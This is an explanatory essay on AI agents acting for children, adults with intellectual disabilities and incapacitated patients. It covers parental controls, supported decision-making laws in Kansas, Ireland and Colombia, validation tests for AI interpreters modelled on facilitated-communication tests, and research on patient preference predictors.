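Parents have few controls over what agents do. The CHATBOT Act would let a parent turn off payments. ChatGPT for Teens has two settings for OpenAI's productivity agent, ChatGPT Work. One controls the agent's access to online services and the other controls its browser. Engadget notes that both are on by default. Such switches are too crude for a representative, because they can't let it book a dental appointment while stopping it from buying a pair of trainers. Whoever appoints a representative should list the specific actions it may take.

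### A confidential question

Leila is 15 and lives in Leeds. She asks the family's agent how to get a chlamydia test without her parents finding out. Her mother set up the agent after Leila's older brother harmed himself, and she has told it to forward everything Leila writes.

If the agent obeys, Leila will probably take her next question to a friend or a search engine. If it quietly leaves this question out of its report, it deceives her mother, who would then have no reason to trust a report that doesn't mention self-harm either. The provider could have avoided both outcomes by refusing the order at the start and telling mother and daughter that the agent doesn't forward health questions from anyone over 12 but does send alerts about serious danger.

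If the provider accepted the order, the agent should have warned Leila before her first message, because a later warning cannot keep her question out of the log. It can still tell her now that her mother receives the conversation, and give her the number of a sexual health clinic. A nurse there can judge whether she is competent to consent, encourage her to tell her mother, and act if the boyfriend turns out to be 30. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child similarly said that online counselling and preventive services should be open to children without parental consent.

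In Sacramento, Leila could consent to the test herself, because California allows that from the age of 12. Under Adam's Law, her chatbot must not try to diagnose her or encourage her to conceal her use of it. It could legally name a clinic, but giving her tips on hiding the chat might break the law. If the CHATBOT Act passed and her mother chose a family account, her mother could read the whole exchange. The bill's rules on those accounts have no exception for health.

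### When the parent is the source of harm

Now suppose Leila asks how to tell whether a rib is broken, and says her father did it. He is the instructor and receives every message, so forwarding this one could get her hurt again.

In California, he could also disable her access, since she is under 16. Under the CHATBOT Act, he could withdraw his consent, and the company would have to suspend, delete or otherwise disable her account, perhaps along with the evidence in it. Adam's Law bars companies from alerting a parent if the alert could put the child at risk of serious harm, but this exception covers only alerts about imminent suicide or self-harm. A separate duty to notify a parent after a child has seriously harmed herself applies "if practicable" and does not include this exception.

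The agent therefore needs a contact outside the household from the first day, one the father can't remove, such as the school's safeguarding lead. When Leila mentions the rib, the agent should stop sending the father copies, preserve the log and tell her who it is contacting. Some alarms will be false. Driscoll and colleagues, for example, used a scenario in which a child asks for a realistic story about hurting someone. Unless the danger is immediate, a person should read the conversation before anyone calls social services.

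If the case reaches court, Leila needs her own representative. In English care proceedings, the court normally appoints a children's guardian, an independent social worker who advises on her best interests. Leila also has a solicitor, who usually follows the guardian's instructions but must follow Leila's if she disagrees with the guardian and is able to instruct. In the United States, states that take federal child-abuse grants must provide a guardian ad litem, a representative for that particular case, when abuse or neglect comes to court. The English arrangement lets the judge hear both what would be best for Leila and what she wants, which an agent with a single instructor would tend to merge.

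A child needs an independent guardian in cases of abuse, when her parents are fighting over her in court, when a parent stands to gain from her inheritance or settlement, when no adult has legal responsibility for her, or when she is competent and disagrees with her parents about something serious. The guardian can use an AI to build a timeline from school and medical records, but should start a new agent for this, because a parent may have spent months telling the old one that the child lies.

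### Predicting what a sick child would choose

Sometimes a child is too ill to express a view. Researchers have proposed preference predictors, which are models that estimate what an incapacitated person would choose. These proposals are mainly for adults, and whether to use the models for children is contested.

The case for setting up an agent is strongest for older teenagers. A 17-year-old with cystic fibrosis, for example, may have spent ten years in and out of hospital and often written about what she would put up with. If she is unconscious, her frightened parents may mistake their own hopes for hers, and a model that draws on her messages might correct that mistake.

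A four-year-old has no settled view to predict, so her doctors and parents have to use the best-interests standard. A model that tried to predict her view would return the usual choice of families like hers, and doctors might mistake that for what she wants. Even with a teenager, the method raises a privacy problem, because she may write less freely if she knows her messages could one day guide her treatment.

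Testing a predictor on teenagers means comparing its output with what they say when asked. A doctor could therefore have asked most of them and written down their answers, and a hospital should do that first. The hospital should use a prediction only if the teenager agreed to it while she was well, and only as one piece of evidence alongside what her parents and doctors know.

### Handing over at eighteen

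When OpenAI determines that a teenager has become an adult, it notifies her and her parent, turns off the parental controls and unlinks their accounts, according to Engadget. This is quick and clear, but if the company mistook a 16-year-old for an adult, her parents would lose their safety alerts until they acted on the notice.

An agent that has managed a girl's affairs since she was four may hold her medical history, passwords, payment authority and standing instructions that her parents wrote when she was nine. The handover should start when she is 16, by letting her read and correct the agent's memory. On her eighteenth birthday, she should become the only person who can instruct the agent, and the provider should cancel every old instruction that she doesn't choose to renew. Her parents' access should end the same day, and the passwords to her accounts should be changed.

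She should also receive the full log, including what her parents ordered and when they overruled her. She should be able to delete the agent's memory, but the provider should warn her that she might need the records in court. In England, a person injured as a child generally has until age 21 to sue. Adam's Law requires companies to keep certain conversations about self-harm for at least three years, so a company could delete a 14-year-old's conversations before she became an adult, unless a lawsuit required it to keep them longer.

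Parents' authority generally ends at 18, even if their son or daughter can't manage an agent alone. Before then, the family of a young person with an intellectual disability should work out which decisions she can make with help, and whether anyone needs a court's permission to make the rest.

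## Supporting adults with intellectual disabilities

Many adults with intellectual disabilities can make their own decisions if they have help. A legal system can provide that help, or it can let someone else decide for them. A UN committee wants states to end the second practice entirely. Few states have done this, so what an AI may do for these adults depends on where they live.

### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

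Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity in all areas of life, on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them, for example by signing a lease or refusing an operation. States must also give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity, with safeguards against undue influence.

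The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the monitoring body, interprets the article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It separates legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, and argues that weak skills never justify taking legal capacity away. The Committee therefore rejects laws that remove a decision from someone because of her diagnosis or because her choice looks harmful. It also rejects the functional test, which checks whether she can understand and weigh the relevant information. It argues that states apply this test in a discriminatory way and that nobody can assess the inner workings of another person's mind accurately enough to deny her a basic right.

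On this reading, states must abolish guardianship for adults, not just offer support alongside it. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the people around her must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than her best interests. This is close to substituted judgement, except that her present gestures and moods also count as evidence.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities opposes substitute decision-making, which its 2014 text defined by three features: the law removes a person's legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against her will, and decisions follow her supposed best interests. *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed the "and" between them to "or", so any one feature is now enough. The definition therefore now covers a court-appointed guardian who follows the person's wishes.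 The Committee also urges states to combat informal substitute decision-making, which would include an AI agent that a family sets up to run an adult's affairs without asking her.

General comments carry weight but do not bind states. In 2025 the Committee was still criticising Finland over the number of people under guardianship, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025). The Irish Times reported in *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026) that Ireland told the Committee in August 2026 that it would keep its reservation to the treaty and allow substitute decisions where "necessary".

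### When support does not produce a decision

People who want to keep some substitute decision-making often take England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 as their model. The Act presumes that every adult has capacity and lets her make unwise decisions. An assessor may find that she lacks capacity for a particular decision only after all practicable steps to help her make it have failed. The assessor then asks whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. If an impairment of her mind or brain prevents any of these, someone else may decide in her best interests, but must consider her past and present wishes.

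An Irish case shows why many lawyers and doctors think a fallback like this is unavoidable. The Irish Times' *Mother distressed that new law requires disabled son’s discharge from wardship* (2026) describes a young man with profound needs who requires two carers at all times. Somebody has to manage the interim payments from his claim over injuries at birth. The judge accepted uncontested evidence that he could not make decisions about his finances or welfare, appointed his mother to make them, and ordered a review of his capacity after three years.

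The evidence was that he enjoys being around people. A supporter could use that to choose between a day centre and an afternoon alone, but not to decide how to invest a settlement. The Committee would ask for the best interpretation of his will, but he has not shown any will about investments. His mother would therefore be making the choice herself, and describing it as his would make it harder to hold her to account.

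The critics are right about cases like his, but the Committee has a point about a larger group of people, whom an assessor may declare incapable after a hurried explanation. The duty to take all practicable steps protects them only if the assessor tries hard. Courts make mistakes too. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that Ireland's highest court sent back a young woman's case because the High Court had misapplied the law's principles when it appointed a representative for her.

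An AI should not assess disability either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) examined whether language models would be more consistent than the professionals on Polish committees that assess disability. The models reproduced both the professionals' inconsistency and their narrow view of how disabled people function.

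### How an agreement works

In a supported decision-making agreement, an adult names the people who will help her decide and describes the help she wants. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 84* (2026), which covers these agreements, became law in April. Suppose Grace, who is 27 and has a moderate intellectual disability, wants to rent a flat in Wichita with a friend and asks her aunt to be her supporter.

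Grace must enter the agreement voluntarily and understand its nature and effect. The agreement lists what her aunt may help with and includes a summary of her aunt's duties for landlords, banks and doctors to read. Both women sign it under penalty of perjury. Her aunt may then collect information, explain the options and their consequences, come to meetings, and help Grace communicate her decision. She owes Grace a fiduciary duty to follow the agreement. She may not decide for Grace, sign for her or exert undue influence.

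The landlord must treat a decision that Grace communicates with her aunt's help as Grace's own. He may refuse to honor the agreement if he knows someone has reported the aunt in good faith for suspected exploitation. Grace can still act alone and can end the agreement in writing at any time. Nobody may use the agreement as evidence that she lacks capacity.

Kansas defines a supporter as an individual aged 18 or older, so Grace could not name an AI as her supporter. Her aunt could use one to explain the lease, but the aunt must keep Grace's information confidential and protect it from unauthorised use. Pasting medical records into a chatbot whose provider trains on users' data could break that duty. The help that the Act authorises includes copies of bank statements but not access to online banking. The aunt's agent also could not click "I accept" on Grace's behalf, because that would be an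 electronic signature. Like any adult, Grace could also run an agent herself. She would then be its instructor, but the agent's provider would not owe her the duties that her aunt does.

The Act leaves out the people with the greatest needs. A person must understand an agreement to make one, and the agreement ends if they become incapacitated. The Committee wants support to be available to everyone, however high their needs, without a test of mental capacity.

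### Ireland, Colombia and the American states

Texas passed a law on supported decision-making agreements in 2015. At least 24 states and the District of Columbia now have comprehensive laws on them, according to the online list *State supported decision making laws and court decisions*, updated in April 2026. At least 18 states require courts or petitioners to consider supported decision-making before guardianship. New York also pays people to help draw up agreements. Baer announced this in *Honoring People's Autonomy Through Supported Decision-Making* as the state's commissioner for developmental disabilities.

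Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into force in April 2023, has three levels of support for adults who need help making decisions now. An assistant helps the person decide, a co-decision-maker decides jointly with her, and a court-appointed representative decides for her. The Act requires all of them to follow her will and preferences rather than her best interests.

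Few people used the two lower levels at first. The government told the Irish parliament that the register held seven assistance agreements and eight co-decision agreements in December 2023 (Oireachtas, 2023). By the end of January 2026 the totals were 202 and 185, according to the law firm Hayes Solicitors' guide, *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*. Courts had made 2,014 representation orders by then, about five for every agreement.

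The Act also abolishes wardship, under which the High Court controlled a person's affairs. Of the first 326 adults to leave wardship, 35 regained full legal capacity, 31 got a co-decision-maker and 260 got a representative. A law built around support can therefore still mostly produce substitute decision-makers. These figures do not show that support fails, because a court had already found all the wards incapable and the register omits families who help informally. About 1,470 adults were still wards in January, and courts may extend their reviews to October 2027 at the latest, according to Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* (2026).

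Colombia came closer to what the Committee wants. Its Law 1996 of 2019 abolished interdiction, the procedure by which judges removed adults' legal capacity, and presumes that every disabled adult has that capacity. People can make support agreements lasting up to five years before a notary or a conciliator. But if someone cannot express her will by any means, a judge can still appoint supporters and authorise one to act for her according to the best interpretation of her wishes.

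### What evaluations have measured

Most research describes how people give support, and less of it examines whether support leaves people better off than guardianship would. *Supported Decision Making in South America* (Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober, 2021) analyses three projects that civil society groups ran in Colombia, Peru and Argentina. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023) draws on 81 papers to describe how disabled adults and their carers experience everyday decisions, which techniques supporters use and what gets in the way. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) examines outcomes, but for people with mental health problems, whose difficulties often come and go.

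In Ireland, gov.ie's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report* announced that a review had found the director of the Decision Support Service, which registers and supervises the arrangements, to be effective. The Mental Health Commission, which runs the service, commissioned the review, which assessed the institution rather than the lives of the people who use it. A wider review of the Act is due by 2028.

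To find out whether agreements work, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without them and record who made each decision, whether others respected it and how it turned out. They would need to make the same comparison to test an AI supporter, with a human supporter as one of the alternatives.

### What an AI supporter could do

Technology already helps many people with intellectual disabilities to communicate through pictures, learn job skills and manage daily tasks. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) found a gap in technology that helps them set goals for their own future, and describes a digital assistant, "It's my life! I choose it", designed to fill it. Parents have a further reason to want such tools, because they worry about what will happen to their son or daughter after they die. *What's going to happen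 after I'm gone?* (2026) studies parents' views on technology for independent living.

An AI supporter could explain a lease as many times as someone needs, at any hour, without getting impatient. It would also cost little, which matters because the Committee wants support to be free or nearly free. It could reach people who have no friend or relative to ask, although a care provider might then use it as an excuse to stop looking for a person who could help.

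The table shows four things an AI could do for Grace.

| Task | Help | Steering | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify | Puts the lease into short sentences and pictures | Leaves out that she owes the full rent if her friend leaves, or opens with eviction | Her aunt compares the summary with the lease |
| Remind | Tells her about a viewing that she booked | Keeps raising the move after she has said no | Grace sets the frequency, and a "no" ends the reminders |
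| Lay out options | Shows the flat, her present home and the choice to wait | Always puts her parents' favourite first | Someone asks again another day, in a different order |
| Speak for her | Reads out a message that she has approved | Turns her "no" into "maybe later" | It plays the message to her first and keeps her own words |

The Committee identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. An AI can steer someone without any of these signs, since a cheerful tone and a fixed order of options may be enough. Some people with intellectual disabilities also tend to say yes to any question. A supporter should therefore ask Grace both "Do you want to move?" and "Do you want to stay here?" on separate occasions, and if she says yes to both, treat her as not yet having decided.

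Helping someone make a decision can be hard to separate from influencing what she decides, as a debate about assisted dying in England shows. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) points out that a bill before Parliament would import the duty to take all practicable steps, so professionals would have to help a terminally ill person with a learning disability gain the capacity to decide to end her life. It notes that some people might wonder where this could become, even inadvertently, helping her decide to do it.

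A supporter who explains again after every "no" and stops at the first "yes" will get many yeses, even if each explanation is fair. Because this decision is so grave, the adult's human supporter should hold the conversations rather than an AI. The supporter should fix the number of conversations in advance and hold them all, whatever the adult says in the first.

### Facilitated communication

Speaking for someone is the riskiest of the four tasks when that person cannot correct the message. Facilitated communication is the clearest example of this danger. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Melbourne in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, an American education professor, popularised it in the United States around 1990. A facilitator supported a disabled person's hand or arm while they pointed at letters or typed. People who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences, and their parents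 were overjoyed.

Some of the messages alleged sexual abuse. In 1992 a 16-year-old girl in Maine appeared to accuse members of her family, and the authorities removed her from her home. Howard Shane, a speech pathologist, then tested the girl and her facilitator, Janyce Boynton, by showing each of them pictures the other could not see. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton accepted that she had written the messages, gave up the method and later campaigned against it.

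In 1993 researchers at the O.D. Heck centre in New York State ran a similar experiment with 12 people with autism and nine facilitators. The typing named a picture correctly only when the person and the facilitator had seen the same one. Other controlled tests had similar results, and scientific and professional bodies now regard the method as discredited. Most facilitators were sincere. They guided the person's hand with small movements they did not notice making, as people do with a Ouija board.

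Mistaking someone else's words for a person's own can also hide what that person thinks. For 23 years, doctors believed that Rom Houben, a Belgian man, was in a vegetative state, until brain scans suggested that he was conscious. The press then published moving messages that he had apparently typed with a facilitator's help. His doctor tested this by showing or telling him 15 objects and words while the facilitator was out of the room, and the typing named none of them. Houben may have been conscious, as the scans suggested, but he did not write the messages.

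### The message-passing test

A simple test settled these cases by checking whether the disabled person could convey to others a message that the helper did not already know.

1. The tester sends the helper out of the room.
2. The tester shows the person an object, or does something with him, that the helper could not guess.
3. The helper returns, and someone who also does not know the answer asks what happened.
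4. The person replies with the helper's usual assistance.
5. A judge who knows neither the person nor the helper compares the reply with a record of what happened.

In the version Shane used, both people look at pictures at the same time, and the tester sometimes secretly shows them different pictures. This version can also identify the author, because the reply may name the picture that only the helper saw.

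Advocates of related methods, in which the helper holds up a letter board without touching the person, often refuse such tests as stigmatising. People dislike having to prove that they can think, and anxiety could make a capable person fail. The tester can reduce both problems by practising first, using familiar objects and making it clear that the helper is being tested. Without a test, the helper's opinions may be attributed to the person for years.

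### A version for an AI interpreter

Suppose Daniel, who is 34, does not speak. A tablet uses a camera and a language model to turn his glances, sounds and gestures into sentences. People with motor neurone disease already use software that expands a few letters into a sentence, but unlike Daniel, they can read the result and reject it. A language model can also write a plausible sentence from almost nothing by drawing on his calendar, past conversations and what people usually say, so a sentence's fluency is no evidence that it came from him.

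His family should first try methods that need no interpretation, such as letting him pick up one of two objects. If they still want the tablet, an independent tester could proceed as follows:

1. Spend several sessions finding four objects that Daniel recognises, and learn how he shows that he wants to stop.
2. Let a random draw choose one object. Show it to him in a room without his carer, the tablet or any other device that feeds the model.
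3. Have the carer bring in the tablet with a second tester who does not know the object, and ask Daniel what he saw.
4. Save the tablet's sentence with the raw video, and have a judge who does not know the object mark which of the four the sentence names.
5. Do this 20 times. Guessing would be right about five times, and ten or more times in only about 1.4% of such tests.
6. Run 20 more trials on a copy of his records that contains a false note, for example that he spent the morning with a ball when he actually saw a cup.
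7. Give the model video of Daniel asleep, and count how often it still produces a message.

If the tablet names the object in the false note 13 times and the real object four times, the model is writing from its records. If it reports that a sleeping man would like some tea, it should not be used to speak for him at all. The carer may also influence the results by angling the tablet or prompting him, so the tester can check for this by repeating the trials with a carer who has seen a different object from the one he saw.

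Passing the test shows only that the tablet is reliable for the kind of message tested. A tablet that reliably reports "cup" may still be wrong when it reports that Daniel wants to leave his care home or that somebody has hit him. To test longer messages, his sister could take him to either the pool or a café and check whether the tablet reports where they went. Staff should follow up any report of abuse at once by looking for other evidence, but should not treat the tablet's wording as his testimony.

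A failed test does not mean that Daniel has nothing to say, because he may have been bored or the camera may misread him. After a failure, his carers should turn off the sentences and go back to the signals they can see. Even after a pass, the tablet should show his actual signal beside each sentence, such as "looked at the door twice" next to "I want to go out". The tester should repeat the trials whenever the provider changes the model, because an update could make it worse at interpreting his signals even if it writes better sentences.

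## Giving instructions that outlast one's own capacity

The agreement Grace could sign with her aunt in Kansas ends if Grace becomes incapacitated. At common law, an ordinary agent's authority also ends when the principal becomes incapacitated. That authority rests on the principal's continuing consent, which means little once she can no longer check the agent's work, change her instructions or dismiss him. The rule protects her from an unsupervised agent, but it also stops a nephew acting as her agent from paying her gas bill when she can no longer pay it herself.

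A principal can avoid this by signing a durable power of attorney while she is competent. In it she states that her nephew's authority will continue after she loses capacity, or will start then. Legislatures created these powers, beginning with Virginia in the 1950s, and England's version is the lasting power of attorney. Her advance consent replaces her continuing consent, but she can no longer supervise her nephew, so the law makes him a fiduciary and lets a court remove him.

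Software keeps running after its authority has lapsed. An agent that has her banking password will keep paying bills whether or not she has signed a durable power of attorney, and her family may not notice that nobody is instructing it any more.

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, discusses "roboagents", chatbots that patients authorise to make medical decisions for them if they lose capacity. A roboagent could be an AI companion that has talked with the patient for years and might know things she never told her children. It could also be a chatbot that nobody has trained on her values, which could only apply general standards, as a hospital ethics committee already can. The essay calls for legal clarity about the status of roboagents, since powers of attorney were written with people in mind. Anyone who has a trustworthy friend or relative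 can avoid the legal question by giving that person durable power of attorney, and that person can then use an AI agent for the work.

### Margo's earlier wishes and her present ones

Someone with the power to make decisions for another person may one day find that she resists the instructions she once gave. Philosophers have debated this problem mostly through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease in her fifties, whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She read mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random from day to day, and she painted the same picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

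In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it. Dworkin defended her precedent autonomy, the authority of wishes formed while competent over decisions made after losing competence. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that only the competent Margo could judge her critical interests, so her refusal should stand. He accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but he thought treating her would still violate her autonomy.

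Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that people sign such documents knowing little about what dementia will be like for them. Many also don't plan their lives as a story that needs a fitting end. The woman in the bed enjoys her days, and she gains nothing if others enforce a document she can't remember. Dresser would put the woman's present interests first.

Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both of them overlooked the capacity to value, which many people keep well into dementia. In her sense, people value something if they think it worth wanting and would consider it a mistake to stop wanting it. They can do this without remembering their lives as a whole. One of her examples is Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who was proud to be helping with a psychologist's research and saw the activities at his day centre as a way of filling time. Jaworska thinks others should help people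 like him live by the values they have now.

Suppose Margo's agent holds her document, and Margo, feverish, says she wants the medicine. On Dworkin's view, the agent should tell the doctors that her refusal stands. On Dresser's view, it should ask for the antibiotics, as long as the treatment isn't a heavy burden and she is likely to go on enjoying her life. On Jaworska's view, someone first has to find out why she wants the medicine. If she wants to get back to her painting because it matters to her, the agent should support treatment. If she has lost the capacity to value anything, her earlier wishes carry weight again.

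Dworkin's view is the easiest to implement in software, since the agent only has to apply a document, but that ease is not a reason to accept it. Jaworska's view is the most useful of the three for everyday decisions, because people with mild or moderate dementia still value many things, but applying it requires a person who spends time with Margo.

Courts have decided similar cases. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's who had asked for euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she tried to get up during the procedure, her relatives held her down. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a doctor may follow such a written request. English law gives more weight to later behaviour. An advance refusal of treatment loses its force if the person does something clearly inconsistent with it, and in 2021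 a judge held that this can include things the person does after losing capacity.

### Predicting what someone would have chosen

A quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when doctors need a key decision, according to studies cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Many people never write an advance directive, and those that exist are often too vague for the decision at hand. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to guess what the patient would want.

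Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong in about a third of hypothetical scenarios. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rate at a third to a half. In research cited in *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025), even spouses disagreed with the patient up to 46.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

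Preferences also change. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences were stable over time. A daughter who remembers a conversation from ten years ago may still be wrong about what her mother wanted last month.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a preference predictor that uses data about the population. It would work in four steps:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health and attitudes, and ask which treatments they would want in various medical scenarios.
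2. A statistical model estimates which characteristics go with which choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, her doctor enters her characteristics.
4. The model returns a probability, such as a 72% chance that she would refuse a ventilator.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. It could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or be a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind treats the patient as merely an example of her age group and religion.

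Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, which uses a language model:

1. The patient chooses, ideally while she is well, which of her emails, messages, posts and medical records the developers may use.
2. The developers train an existing language model further on those texts. This fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the words that she would produce.
3. They can add her answers to hypothetical medical choices, and give more weight to the sources that she thinks represent her best.
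4. When she loses capacity, a doctor or relative describes the situation and asks the model what she would choose.
5. The surrogate weighs the answer alongside everything else they know about her.

People seem to like the idea of using AI to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them incapacitated. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were also in favour. But no predictor was in clinical use, so both groups were judging only the idea.

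No known trial has tested the accuracy of patient preference prediction on real incapacitated patients. In March 2025, Refolo and colleagues found no working prototype for clinical practice. A year later, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. They cite another team's preliminary prototype, which was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as a typical surrogate. However, that test used the stated preferences of people who could still be asked.

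Earp and colleagues also cite a study by Park and colleagues in which a language model used interviews to predict people's survey answers with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how often people matched their own answers two weeks later, and the model's raw accuracy was nearer 69%. The survey covered social attitudes rather than medical treatment.

A trial on real patients would be hard to run. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether the prediction was right, and if doctors withhold treatment because of it, the patient may die. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make a prediction from older data, then compare it with what the person said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovery. Patients having major surgery would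 be good candidates, because they often become confused afterwards and usually recover.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not justify using the personalised predictor. If a patient's messages show what she wanted, her family can read them. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training data, which makes it a population predictor that sounds like her.

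Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support and repeated its teaching to her family for years, but recently told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it. Fine-tuning would favour the view that appears most often, so the model would probably answer that Alice wants to stay on life support. A reader who saw the dates and recipients of her messages might conclude otherwise.

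Marchegiani proposes a retriever instead. It would search Alice's messages for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. Her family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean. This would expose more private information about Alice and her friends than a prediction would, so Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

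Earp and colleagues published their defence a month before Marchegiani's paper, but parts of it bear on her argument. They want surrogates to weigh a predictor's output alongside other evidence. That output could also include supporting evidence, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The family would have to check that the email exists, because language models sometimes invent evidence, and they would need something like Marchegiani's retriever to do so.

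Her dilemma overlooks that much of the evidence about a person is neither decisive nor irrelevant. A woman may have turned down a knee operation, complained about her mother's last months in hospital and kept working through chemotherapy. None of these facts alone settles whether she would want a ventilator. A model might combine them better than her tired son could, but that would need to be tested in a trial.

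The retriever also interprets more than Marchegiani admits. In her sample output, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she might refuse life support, although many donors would want every chance to live. A retriever should show such items without sorting them into evidence for and against life support. With that change, it is the safer tool for now, because a family can see when there is little evidence.

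Funer and Hempeler would rather put effort into helping people decide while they still can, though they accept that predictors may be useful when nothing else is available. A directive is good evidence of what someone wants, but by signing it she also makes a decision and authorises others to carry it out, which even an accurate prediction can't do.

In *PreCare*, Hsu and colleagues built one form of such help, a website with three AI assistants that interview users about their values, answer medical questions and go through the consequences of each choice. When 12 users tried the website with and without the assistants, the assistants improved their knowledge and confidence, and 92% preferred the version that had them. The sample was tiny, and nobody followed the users to see whether their decisions held up later.

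The researchers also watched human teams at work in a Taiwanese hospital. A social worker told them about a patient who said nothing during the consultation and chose every available treatment. The relatives were shocked, and their repeated questions revealed that the patient wanted to die with dignity. The patient then had to sign a new document. Without those questions, the first document would have misled the doctors. An AI assistant could prevent such mistakes by asking good questions, though leading questions could cause them.

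Predictors and directives can also work together. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to let a model draft a directive for someone who is still competent, so that she can correct and approve it. If she reads the draft before approving it, her approval would turn the model's guess into her own decision.

### What the ACPAgent study measured

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested how people would train an AI to speak for them. They recruited 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, six of whom could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. The participants told a prototype called ACPAgent what they enjoyed in life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each one, they decided whether they would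 want doctors to try to restart their heart before seeing the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, they had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then accepted its answer after reading the reasons. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases (75%). An incapacitated person can't be persuaded afterwards, so 75% is the better guide to how well the agent might do as a proxy.

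Even that figure depends heavily on the scenarios. Sim and colleagues publish every decision, and most people wanted resuscitation in the two milder scenarios and refused it in the three worse ones. A rule that gave everyone those same answers would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. The rule has an advantage in this comparison because it is based on the same answers it is tested against. Still, the agent, which had information about each person, matched only three more choices.

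The study does show that people can use such an agent to think. One participant felt that the agent was training her to plan properly, and another said it gave her words for what she felt. A third complained that it was too agreeable. The study doesn't show whether the nine reversals were second thoughts or deference to a fluent argument. All the participants were competent, the illnesses were hypothetical and each person attended one session, so the results don't show how well the agent would represent someone three years into dementia.

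### Who certifies that capacity is gone

If a power of attorney starts when someone loses capacity, somebody has to certify the loss. Many American documents name one or two doctors to do this. The certificate should cover a particular kind of decision, because a woman who can no longer manage her pension may still know where she wants to live.

Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, tested whether language models could help assess legal capacity. They summarized the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to a hospital for assessment, using a standard format and leaving out the conclusions. For each person, three models then chose among five outcomes, from no guardianship to full guardianship. The researchers compared the models' answers with the recommendations of a board made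 up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a forensic doctor.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the board in 86.3% of cases, but always recommending full guardianship would have matched the board in 65.8%. The models did worst on the 27 people for whom the board recommended a milder form of guardianship that people request themselves because of age, disability or illness. No model got more than eight of these cases right, and the models usually recommended full guardianship instead. This is partly because the summaries left out whether the person had asked for help, but Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

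Specialists had also done much of the work for the models by examining each person and recording their findings. The models' answers were stable when the researchers repeated the test a month later, but a model that answers consistently also repeats its mistakes. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that such systems should never decide on their own.

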